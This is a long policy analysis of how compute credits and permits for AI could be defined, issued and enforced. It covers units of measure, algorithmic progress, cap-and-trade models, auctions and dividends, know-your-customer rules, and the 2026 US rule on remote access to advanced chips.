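Chip controls based on arithmetic speed have run into this problem. *Ban the H20* (Somala) argued that US export rules aimed at training hardware overlooked chips good at inference. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has about 15% of the H100's 16-bit arithmetic rate but more memory bandwidth. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that also takes account of memory and the links between chips (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold by that index, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A unit based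 only on arithmetic would serve holders badly if their credits were for inference.

### Benchmarks and bundles

A benchmark is a standard test of how fast a machine does a particular job, so it captures memory and software as well as arithmetic. InferenceMax, for instance, runs every night and measures tokens per second. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* notes that the result depends on how many requests the machine is serving. Serving many customers at once gets more out of each chip but makes each customer wait longer, so an operator could advertise a score measured at one load and run the machine at another. Better software also raises the score of the same chips.

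Particle physicists have replaced a benchmark unit while it was in use. From 2009, the computing centres that process data from CERN's Large Hadron Collider rated their processors in HS06, a score based on a commercial test suite from 2006. The suite's publisher later retired it, and physics programs had changed so much that the score no longer predicted their speed well. In April 2023 the centres began moving to HEPscore23, which runs seven programs from the physicists' own experiments. They scaled the new score to match the old one on a reference server, and a centre could keep its old scores for machines it already owned.

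The change was fairly easy because centres pledge capacity afresh each year and don't trade it. The two scores can differ on machines other than the reference server. If old and new credits were both tradable, holders would redeem each kind on the machines where it entitled them to more computation, and the operators of those machines would owe more work than they had planned for.

Computer companies looked for a single unit in the early 2000s, when they hoped to sell computing like electricity. IBM had a "service unit", Sun a "Sun Power Unit" and HP a "computon", though Techdirt's *Searching For Computing's Kilowatt* (2003) remarked that HP had no idea what a computon would contain. Bernardo Huberman, a researcher at HP, still hoped to combine processing, memory, storage and bandwidth into one unit, according to The Economist's *Who wants to buy a computon?* (2005). He expected this to take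 another decade. Sun meanwhile sold processing and storage separately, at $1 an hour and $1 per gigabyte per month.

Sun's approach was sounder. If a computon were a weighted sum of its four parts, an operator could supply whichever part was cheapest, and a customer who needed processors might receive disk space. If it were a fixed bundle, most customers would pay for parts they didn't use.

### Electricity and tokens

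Electricity has a unit that everybody accepts, and a supplier outside the data centre measures it. The 10,000 H100s, at their maximum of 700 watts each, would use 5 million kilowatt-hours in the month, not counting cooling. But a B200 does 16-bit arithmetic at about 2.3 times the H100's rate and uses 1.4 times the power, so the same electricity allowance would cover about 1.6 times as much computation if B200s replaced the H100s.

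Bornstein and Bedi object to a proposed tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres because it would penalise those that run on clean energy and encourage companies to relocate. The clean-energy objection applies to climate policy, but a limit on AI would have no reason to treat an operation differently because it ran on solar power. Still, electricity is more useful for checking a compute account than as the account's unit.

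Model tokens are closest to what most people want from AI. *AI Token Futures Market* (Xing, 2026) argues that tokens are already standard enough to trade, because the industry quotes prices per million tokens and customers care about quality and speed rather than which chip ran the model. Although models divide text into tokens differently, Xing compares the token to the kilowatt-hour, and differences in token quality to those between crude oils from different fields.

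The comparison with oil works only if someone grades the tokens. A token from a model with a billion parameters takes about a hundredth as much computation as one from a model with 100 billion. Xing finds that prices for tokens of equivalent capability can differ more than tenfold between providers. An operator could also switch to a model that cuts words into smaller pieces and so deliver less text for the same number of tokens. A token credit therefore has to specify the model, or at least a standard of quality and a way of dividing text into tokens.

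It would also need updating. According to Xing, a million output tokens from a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost about $60 early that year and under $1.50 two years later. An old claim on GPT-4 tokens would have lost most of its value even if the operator delivered every token. A claim on "the best current model" would have stayed useful, but an operator could not know in advance what it would cost to honour.

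### Why a fixed FLOP credit buys more each year

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. A permit for 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP therefore allows a more capable model each year, even if the regulator issues no more permits.

Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls vary widely. A 2024 analysis by Ho and colleagues found that the pre-training compute needed fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale, estimates about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. It estimates a 16- to 60-fold fall a year by comparing the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far.

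| Yearly gain | FLOP needed after two years to match 10<sup>25</sup> today |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 16-fold | 3.9 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could match these with much less compute, partly because the originals had been wasteful. Sixfold a year is the safer figure for planning, but even at that rate, a fixed cap on compute would allow 36 times as much effective compute after two years.

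Anthropic's disclosure is consistent with this. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that much of the recent gain in capability had come from better algorithms and that a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP could miss some capable models. Anthropic had called that threshold a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

### Re-basing

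An issuer can offset this progress by re-basing the credit, which means reducing the FLOP each one permits. Suppose a credit permits 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP and a company holds 100,000 of them, enough for 10<sup>25</sup>. After a year of sixfold progress, the issuer cuts each credit to a sixth. The company can still train roughly the model it had planned if it knows the new methods, but if a rival discovered them and kept them secret, the company loses five sixths of its usable computation with no efficiency gain to make up for it.

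Small users could lose in the same way even if every method were public. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In his made-up example, a technique makes a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP four times as efficient but a run of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient. If an issuer then divided all credits by four, the large developer would keep its former capability, while the small one would have little more than a quarter of its own.

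The issuer also needs a measure of progress to set the factor. One option is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies use it in setting common limits, and Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in response, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, including that it doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers train it to solve problems and write code. Loss also couldn't replace the FLOP as the unit, because holders can't add two models' losses together or sell half of one.

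Even a well-chosen factor can backfire if holders know about it in advance. A company that expects its credits to shrink to a sixth next January has a strong reason to train in December, so a cap meant to slow development would bring it forward. The issuer could instead leave existing credits alone and issue fewer new ones, but then anyone who had saved old credits could use them with next year's more efficient methods. Short-lived credits would limit both problems, since few would still be valid when the rate changed.

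Capacity claims should not be re-based for algorithmic progress. The cancer laboratory with the teacher's 500 GPU-hours may run simulations that have gained nothing from better ways to train language models, and cutting its hours would break the promise. When the operator replaces its H100s with newer chips, the laboratory needs the issuer to convert its hours fairly, on a basis that suits the laboratory's programs.

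## Issuing credits: the total, the shares and the expiry date

Once an issuer has chosen a unit, it has to decide how many credits to create, who gets them and how long they last. With capacity claims, the available machines limit how many credits can be used. If an operator can supply 1 million GPU-hours a year and the issuer creates credits for 1.2 million, it is counting on holders to leave a sixth of them unused, and it loses that margin if holders can sell their spare credits to people who will use them. With permits, a legislature or the parties to a treaty must set the total, which has no effect if it is higher than the amount of computation people would use anyway.

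For 2005, the first year of the EU's carbon market, governments handed out about 4% more allowances than companies turned out to need. The price fell by more than half within weeks of the first emissions figures coming out in spring 2006. By the end of 2007 it was close to zero, because companies couldn't carry those allowances over into the next period. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, points out that regulators then tightened the cap and that the emissions it covers have since fallen by roughly 47%, though recessions and subsidies for renewable power also contributed.

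A compute cap that was too generous would not stay too generous for long. By Li's figures, the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If use grew at the same rate, a cap at twice the current level would start to limit it after about nine months. After a year, a cap at the current level would be preventing more than 60% of the computation that companies would otherwise do. The issuer therefore needs a schedule of totals for several years ahead.

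### Past use and benchmarks

Bornstein and Bedi describe two formulas that carbon markets use to divide free allowances. Grandfathering bases a company's allowance on its past use:

*A* = *γH*,

where *A* is the allowance, *H* the company's use in a baseline period and *γ* a factor between 0 and 1. With *γ* at 0.9, a company that used 100 units gets 90. The rule is simple, but it gives newcomers nothing, and a company that sees it coming has a reason to run its chips hard during the baseline period. An older baseline would prevent this, but it would soon be out of date. A company that had grown 2.6-fold a year would get only 13% of its current use from a baseline two years old.

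Benchmarking bases the allowance on what the company produces now:

*A* = *O* × *B* × *C*.

For a steelmaker, *O* is the tonnes of steel it makes and *B* is a benchmark for the carbon dioxide released per tonne. California has set benchmarks at 90% of the industry average, and the EU bases its benchmarks on the best tenth of producers in each product area. The assistance factor, *C*, is usually 1. A regulator can raise it for companies that might move abroad, or lower it for those that broke the rules the year before. A mill that emits less per tonne than the benchmark has allowances left over to sell.

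The formula works for steel because the product, steel, is different from what the cap limits, carbon dioxide. A compute cap limits computation itself, so it has no obvious equivalent of the steel.

### A cap on inference

In January 2026 Bornstein and Bedi proposed such a cap to make AI more efficient and reduce its emissions. It would cover inference for consumers but not training, since they fear that a limit on all computing would harm research. Each year, companies above a set number of FLOP would receive "AI Allowances", denominated in power, which they could use, sell or save. The allowances would be free so that companies don't move to countries without a cap.

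The plan uses the benchmark formula, with a company's own FLOP as its output and watts per FLOP as the benchmark. Suppose the benchmark is one unit of energy per unit of computation, and two companies each do 100 units of computation. Each gets 100 allowances. If one uses only 80 units of energy, it can sell 20 allowances. If the other uses 125, it has to buy 25 more or do less computation.

Bornstein and Bedi expect these sales to support startups and academics. But a startup or a university below the FLOP threshold isn't in the scheme, so it would have no allowances to sell.

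Their mathematical argument starts with a company that chooses how much computation, *x*, to use. More computation improves its service, with diminishing returns, and each unit costs *a*. The company maximises

*u* = −*x*<sup>−*k*</sup> − *ax*,

where *k* describes how quickly the service improves. It stops when another unit would cost as much as it is worth, at

*x*\* = (*k*/*a*)<sup>1/(*k*+1)</sup>.

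Under the cap, the company receives an allowance *F* and can sell *y* units of it at a price *b*. A negative *y* means that it buys. It now maximises −*x*<sup>−*k*</sup> − *ax* + *by*, with *x* + *y* no greater than *F*, and the answer becomes

*x*\* = (*k*/(*a* + *b*))<sup>1/(*k*+1)</sup>.

Each unit now costs the company *a* to run plus the *b* it could have earned by selling the allowance, so the company computes less. Bornstein and Bedi conclude that companies "provably use fewer FLOPs" under cap-and-trade.

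The proof assumes a positive price, however, and whether there is one depends on the cap. Take two identical companies with *k* = 1 and *a* = 0.01. Without a cap, each uses 10 units. If they share a cap equally and trade only with each other, the price has to settle where their combined use equals the cap:

| Joint cap | Permit price | Each company uses | Each company's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
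| 5 | 0.15 | 2.5 | −0.425 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 5 | −0.25 |
| 15 | 0.008 | 7.5 | −0.208 |
| 20 or more | 0 | 10 | −0.2 |

A joint cap of 10 halves the two companies' computation. A cap above 20 changes nothing, as in the early EU market, because neither company needs to buy credits.

The table also casts doubt on a second claim, that the scheme may leave participating companies better off. If one of these companies received 10 units and could sell at 0.03, it would use 5, sell 5 and raise its utility from −0.2 to −0.1. But if both companies received 10, both would want to sell and neither would buy. When companies trade only with one another, their payments cancel out, and the group as a whole loses by computing less than it wanted. Some companies can still gain at the others' expense. The benefits that Bornstein and Bedi hope for, such as lower emissions, go to people outside the model.

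### When using more earns a larger allowance

The proof also treats the allowance *F* as fixed, whereas the plan's own formula makes it grow with the company's computation. Suppose each unit a company uses brings it *c* units of allowance. Using a unit then costs it only *b*(1 − *c*) in lost sales, and its best choice becomes

*x*\* = (*k*/(*a* + *b*(1 − *c*)))<sup>1/(*k*+1)</sup>.

At a permit price of 0.03, the company in the example uses 5 units if its allowance is fixed (*c* = 0). It uses 6.3 if *c* is 0.5 and 10 if *c* is 1, the same as with no cap. If the company beats the benchmark and *c* is 1.2, it uses 15.8, because the scheme pays it to compute.

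The cap would still fail to limit computation in a real market, where the price would adjust. Suppose an efficient company gets 1.2 units of allowance for each unit it uses and an inefficient one gets 0.7. Supply and demand balance at a price of about 0.017. The efficient company then uses 12.2 units and the inefficient one 8.2, which together is slightly more than the 20 they used before, although moving the work to the efficient company may save electricity.

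Bornstein and Bedi mention the EU's practice of basing output on a two-year average and adjusting allowances only when it changes by 15%. The delay in receiving allowances makes extra computation less rewarding, but the 15% threshold gives a company that has grown by 14% a strong reason to reach 15%. A separate rule keeps the EU's total fixed: free allowances have to fit within the overall cap, and regulators scale them all down if they don't. An AI scheme would need the same rule, or an allowance based on something other than the company's own computation.

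### Permits weighted by risk

Christoph wants permits to reward safety as well as limit computation. His proposal applies only to high-stakes training runs, which a regulator would identify by their compute and by signs of what the model can do. The regulator caps the total compute for these runs, and developers buy and trade permits for it. Independent evaluators assess each developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse, and their findings set a multiplier:

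permits needed = computation × risk multiplier.

Christoph gives no numbers, but suppose one permit covers 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP and costs $100. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would cost $10 million in permits at a multiplier of 1, $15 million at 1.5 and $8 million at 0.8. A developer that could lower its multiplier from 1.5 to 0.8 would save $7 million, so it would be willing to spend up to that much on better safeguards. If a looser cap reduced the permit price to $1, the same improvement would save $70,000.

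The multiplier loosens the cap on physical computation. If every developer improved its rating from 1 to 0.5, the same permits would cover twice as much training. That might be acceptable if the ratings were accurate, but evaluators would have to rate a run before anyone knew what the model could do. They could base the initial rating on the developer's security and earlier models, then adjust the number of permits owed after testing the new model.

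Christoph compares his multipliers to the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier loans, and acknowledges that those rules can be gamed. Regulators let large banks calculate their own risk weights, then later set a minimum for the results because the banks' figures were so low. A compute regulator would be wise to set a minimum multiplier from the start. Christoph also warns that developers might split their work to stay below the threshold, and that governments could use monitoring to watch private research.

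### Auctions and a citizens' dividend

An issuer that sells permits doesn't have to judge who deserves them, and it receives the money. Christoph would spend some of it on auditors and testing facilities in countries that have few. The most ambitious auction scheme is "Plan A", which Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and four co-authors set out in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026). In this scenario, the US and China agree in 2029 to slow AI down, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* recommends the agreement but does not forecast it.

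In Plan A, countries cap the production of robots and AI chips. Permits to build them are "sold to the highest bidder and can be freely traded", according to the passage quoted in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. These permits cover building machines, whereas those in Bornstein and Bedi's scheme cover using them. A company pays once for each machine and can then run it day and night, so the issuer needs to count chips but not operations. The drawback is that the same cap applies to a chip that trains a more powerful model and one that answers customers' questions.

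Rodriguez and Cox report that the cap allows one doubling a year. If the world had 100 million H100-equivalents, the issuer would auction permits for another 100 million in the first year and 200 million in the second. The system leaves out phones and home computers at first. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of all such devices in the world, linked together, and that nobody could link that many secretly. The plan would extend the cap to consumer hardware if production looked set to reach about twice the current level.

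The proceeds pay for a citizens' dividend. By 2036–37 in the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs. The dividend is $1 million a year, rising to $10 million by 2040, according to an episode of the podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*. Paying $1 million to each of 340 million Americans would take $340 trillion a year, about eleven times the US economy in 2025. The dividend therefore depends on the scenario's economic growth, which reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, critics dispute the assumptions behind that growth, including how quickly the economy would adopt AI. They also warn that slowing down could make a later breakdown of the agreement more explosive.

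*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* says that Plan A amounts to a tax on capital combined with a basic income. A small group still owns the machines, and the public receives part of what the machines earn. Companies would find this harder to evade than an ordinary tax, because they would have to pay before they build. Many people doubt that governments would agree to the plan. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi lists the main objections, including that neither the US nor China would sign and that controls on compute lead to authoritarian government. He thinks the plan deserves serious work but doesn't endorse it.

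### Equal shares

An issuer could instead give the credits themselves to the public, as in Altman's token share. If people sold all their credits to AI companies at the market price, the result would be much the same as an auction with a dividend. But each person could choose to keep their credits, and would bear the risk of selling at a bad time.

Equal shares of today's machines would be small. The 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted in January 2026 could supply about 16 GPU-hours a year for each person on Earth. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that is worth $32.

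*Redistributive Policies* also warns that equal holdings of capital would stop reducing inequality if people could transfer or accumulate them. The warning applies to compute credits if holders can sell their right to all future issues. Someone short of money might sell a lifetime's credits for one payment, and a few buyers could end up with most of the supply. An issuer can let people sell this year's credits but not later ones, so that they keep receiving an income.

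### Shares for each kind of work

An issuer can also earmark credits for particular uses. Dean and Larsen propose limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable. In their example, a company cuts that share from 64% to 19% and raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of rapid AI self-improvement, by a year. Because the cap applies to a share of compute, a company that doubles its chips can still double the compute it uses for this research.

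In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether extra compute for safety research should come from customers or from capability research. In his model, taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. Customers are the better source if they would get most of the compute freed when capability research ends. With his baseline numbers, the threshold is a customer share of 63.5% after that point. These numbers rest on assumed risks, so they help explain the trade-off but shouldn't be used to set quotas.

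### Quotas for countries

In January 2025, the US government tried to divide AI chips among countries with the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule set no limit for 18 close allies and excluded China and other countries under arms embargoes. Most other countries each got a quota for 2025 to 2027 of 790 million units of total processing performance (the chip rating described earlier), or about 50,000 H100s. A country that signed an agreement with the US could get twice as many.

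The quota didn't depend on population, past use or output. India and Malta would each have had 50,000 chips, or one for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 11 in Malta. A country that didn't want its quota couldn't sell it to another country.

The exceptions mattered as much as the quotas. An approved company could import up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents into a country by the end of 2027 without using the country's quota. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for one buyer didn't count towards the quota either, so 30 such buyers could have imported more in a year than the whole national quota. The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, so the quotas were never tested.

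### Saving, borrowing and expiry

Carbon markets generally let companies save allowances for later years. Bornstein and Bedi would allow this for compute too, though their model covers a single year and leaves saving out. Saving does little harm in a carbon market, because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet about as much whether a company emits it this year or next. But under a cap on training, a company that saved permits for 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP a year for five years could use them all on one run of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which may be what the cap was meant to prevent.

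When credits are claims on capacity, saved credits outlast the machine time behind them. Suppose an issuer creates credits each year for everything its machines can do, and holders save 20% of each year's credits. After three years they have saved 60% of a year's supply. In the fourth year they could demand 160% of what the machines can deliver, and the machine time left unused in earlier years can't be used to meet that demand.

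If credits expire after one year, the backlog of unspent credits can never exceed a year's issue, but holders will rush to use what they have left just before the deadline. Issuing a twelfth of the credits each month, with each batch valid for a year, spreads the deadlines out. The issuer could also shrink every balance gradually. If holders save 20% of each year's issue and the issuer cancels half of all savings at the end of the year, the backlog settles at 20% of a year's issue instead of continuing to grow.

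Borrowing means using next year's credits now. It helps a laboratory with an urgent job, but under a cap meant to slow development, it lets computation happen sooner. A company that has borrowed heavily also has a strong reason to lobby for more credits to be issued next year, and it may go bankrupt before it returns the credits. Allowing a small amount of borrowing for capacity claims, and no borrowing for permits, would avoid most of these problems.

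*Optimizing scrip systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2012) models a community whose members earn credits by doing jobs for one another and can spend them only within that community. When some members hoard credits, fewer circulate, and the issuer can compensate by creating more. But if it creates too many, everyone feels rich enough to stop working and the system collapses. Creating more compute credits carries an extra risk, because hoarders may later spend their savings on machines the issuer has already promised to others.

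*A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda et al., 2023) describes a currency that rewards people for waiting. Two people who want the same resource bid units of "karma". The higher bidder gets the resource and gives up karma, which goes either to the other bidder or to everyone, so the total stays the same. If one laboratory with a deadline bids 6 and another bids 2, the first runs its job now and the second has more karma to bid when it has a deadline of its own. Because nobody can buy karma with money, a rich laboratory can't use its wealth to outbid a poor one.

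In their simulations, karma gave efficient and fair results when people cared enough about the future. It worked less well when people's needs differed, and the researchers suggested redistributing karma to correct this. The method suits a shared research cluster, where the same users return week after week. A company that needs one very large training run and then nothing for a year would have little reason to wait its turn.

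## Deciding whose computation it was

Credits cannot limit anyone's use of computation until the law settles whose account to debit for each hour of chip time. Several organisations are usually involved in that hour, and each can argue that the computation was somebody else's.

Suppose a software company offers an app that answers doctors' questions. A leasing company owns 100 H100s, and a data-centre company runs them. A cloud reseller rents all 100 for a 30-day month, or 72,000 GPU-hours, and uses them to run a language model licensed from its developer. The reseller sells the model's answers to the software company. Answering the doctors' questions uses 54,000 GPU-hours, and the reseller's own tests and idle time account for the other 18,000.

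Suppose a law makes everyone involved in large-scale AI computing retire one permit per GPU-hour. The chip owner, the operator and the reseller would each retire 72,000 permits, and the developer and the software company 54,000 each. That makes 324,000 permits for 72,000 GPU-hours. If the law charges only "the user", the total could fall to zero. The operator might say the user is the reseller, the reseller might say it is the software company, and the software company might say it is the doctors, who each use too little to be worth regulating.

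### Who should surrender the permit

The law has to pick one link in the chain, which carbon-market specialists call the point of obligation.

| Who retires the permits | GPU-hours covered | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | 72,000 | May be a lender that never learns what the chips do |
| Operator | 72,000 | May be in a country outside the scheme |
| Reseller | 72,000 | Some chips have no reseller, while others pass through several |
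| Model developer | 54,000 | Can't tell who is running a model that anyone can download |
| Paying customer | 54,000 | Leaves out tests and idle time |
| End user | 54,000 | Would need an account for every doctor |

The operator is the best party to hold responsible for the permits. Each chip has only one operator at a time, and the operator can refuse to start a job until it has the permits. It can buy them itself and raise its prices, or ask customers to hand them over first. California's carbon market treats petrol similarly, with fuel suppliers surrendering the allowances and drivers paying more at the pump. The law also has to cover companies that run their own chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI company shouldn't escape oversight by calling its use internal.

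If only operators have to surrender permits, a customer can avoid the cap by renting chips in a country without one. California has the same problem with electricity from other states, and makes the importer surrender the emission allowances. A compute law could likewise require customers to surrender permits for hours they buy from operators outside the scheme. If both countries had caps, the customer would need a receipt showing that the operator had already retired a permit for each hour. Otherwise, the two of them would have to surrender two permits for the same hour.

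If operators retire all the permits and every GPU-hour requires the same number, the regulator doesn't need to know whose computation it was, because the cap works equally well whoever used the chips. The customer's identity matters when the rules distinguish between customers, as with a limit for each company, a risk multiplier or an equal share for every citizen.

Some rules also depend on the purpose of the work, such as the cap on capability research that Dean and Larsen proposed. Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" in a filing that Gan quotes, and moves it between research and customers as it sees fit. Gan adds that cloud providers can tell training from inference, but that safety research is harder to distinguish from capability research. Knowing the customer's name doesn't show which kind of research the customer is doing.

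### Identifying the customer

Banks have to find out who their customers are so they can spot money laundering. Heim and colleagues want large cloud providers to play a similar part in AI regulation by checking identities, keeping records of use and, in some cases, cutting off customers who break the rules.

US Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, called for American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report any who trained highly capable models. A rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have required providers to collect each customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means of payment and the IP addresses used to access the account. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to American customers whose computing reached the scale of the most advanced models. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

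A company's name reveals little about who is behind it, so the proposed rule also required providers to identify a customer's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. This meant anyone who owned at least 25% of the customer or had substantial control over it. Someone who owns 60% of a holding company that owns half of the customer has an indirect stake of 30% and would count. Five partners with 20% each would not qualify through ownership, but the provider would still have to name whichever of them ran the company.

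The provider then has to work out how much computing each customer used. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that providers keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours. The total matters because a customer can do the same amount of computing with fewer chips over a longer period. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 300 days uses 7.2 million GPU-hours, as does one that rents 10,000 for 30 days. A provider that looked only at cluster size would notice the second customer but might overlook the first.

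If the total resets every January, a customer can split its work across two totals by doing half in December and half in January. A total over the previous twelve months, updated daily, avoids this.

### Adding up several providers

Suppose the limit is 7.2 million GPU-hours a year and a company rents 3 million from each of three providers. It has used 9 million, but each provider has seen only 3 million and has no reason to report anything. Somebody has to know that the three figures belong to the same company and add them up.

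A company may sign one contract through a London subsidiary and another through a firm in Delaware, so the names on its contracts may not match. Financial regulators use a 20-character code called the Legal Entity Identifier, which comes with a record of the parent company if the holder has reported one. If every provider sent the regulator its customers' codes and GPU-hours each month, the regulator could total the hours used by each corporate group. Without a common code, it would have to match names by hand. It would miss some subsidiaries and might attribute one company's hours to another with a similar name.

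Providers may not want to reveal their customer lists. Sending a hash of each customer's code instead wouldn't hide much, since the codes are public and there are only a few million of them. Anyone could hash them all and look for matches. A hash that also depends on a secret key would keep outsiders from doing this, though whoever held the key could still identify every customer.

The reports also have to mark resold hours. In the medical app example, the operator would report 72,000 GPU-hours for the reseller, and the reseller would report 54,000 of the same hours for the software company. A regulator who added the two reports together would count 126,000 hours on chips that could supply only 72,000.

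### The US rule on remote access

A US rule now depends on this kind of attribution. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to companies with headquarters in China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a third country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had held in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

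*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, narrows that exemption. It requires a licence to export advanced AI chips, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country if the person doing so has "knowledge" that they are for a data centre that will give certain companies a significant volume of computing power. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The bureau decides applications case by case.

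"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), or about 760 H100s or 330 B200s, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because TPP is a rate, the rule limits how much computing power customers have at one time, but not how long they can use it. A Chinese company with 750 H100s at 40% utilisation could do 9.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a year without crossing the threshold. One that rented 7,500 for a month at the same utilisation would do less in total, about 7.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but would have almost ten times the threshold amount of computing power.

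The operator has to add up the chips in "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and balance work between them as a unified whole. Two sites with 500 H100s each for a Chinese customer exceed the threshold only if they are linked. The same customer could therefore rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, for a total of 7,000, without any operator needing a licence. Chips scattered this way are poorly suited to training one large model, but they would be adequate for inference or many small experiments.

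The rule classifies customers by their corporate parent rather than by where they signed the contract, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company counts as Chinese wherever it operates. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance of 31 May 2026 in which the bureau had confirmed the same principle for sales of the chips themselves. The rule also covers indirect access, so putting a reseller between the operator and the Chinese company doesn't avoid it.

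The customer's use of the chips matters in one case, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. The same chips can run a language model, so an operator relying on this exemption has to know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is.

The duty to get a licence falls first on whoever ships or hands over the chips. Under US export regulations, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, and officials can infer that someone knew if they deliberately avoided finding out. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

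The duty to get a licence can arise years after the sale. Suppose a Norwegian operator bought 5,000 H100s in 2025 for local customers and now wants to lease 1,000 to the Singapore subsidiary. The chips stay in their racks, but US export law treats a change in their use as a transfer, so the operator needs a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the current holder of the chips took no part in the original sale. The rule also covers American chips inside foreign-made equipment, however small their share of its value.

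Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The law firm Morrison Foerster says some of the bureau's statements about whether those earlier arrangements were legal are contestable. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January, and the firm suggests that companies use them to question the threshold and how operators add up linked sites.

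The rule also restores border controls for some countries. Exporters now need a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. The same document formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and its unused national quotas.

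The rule puts the main burden on operators and requires them to identify the companies behind subsidiaries and resellers, as a permit scheme with limits for each company would also have to do. It creates no credits and does not require anyone to report how many operations a Chinese customer performed. By early December 2026 it had been in force for only two weeks, too short a time to show whether operators can identify these companies reliably.

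### An outside estimate of who uses the chips

Outsiders without access to customer records have to infer who uses the world's chips from public clues. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, so sales figures don't show who uses them. In September 2026, Epoch AI published separate estimates of the computing capacity available to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI.

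Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing capacity. OpenAI had disclosed that its computing used about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI allowed for rounding and for the chance that the figure included cooling, then divided the power among the types of chip that Nvidia was selling as OpenAI's capacity grew. The result was 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true number lies between 1.25 and 2.19 million. As a check, Epoch AI made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on cloud computing that year and got 1.64 million.

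For Anthropic at the end of 2024 it had only the spending to go on. Epoch AI put that at a yearly rate of about $3.58 billion and the price of an H100-equivalent at $1.95 an hour, so

3.58 billion ÷ (1.95 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 209,000 H100-equivalents,

with a range of 145,000 to 298,000. For 2025 the clues conflict. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing, but a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors gave Anthropic about three quarters as much electrical capacity. Anthropic may have paid less for its chips or added most of them late in the year, and OpenAI may have misjudged a competitor.

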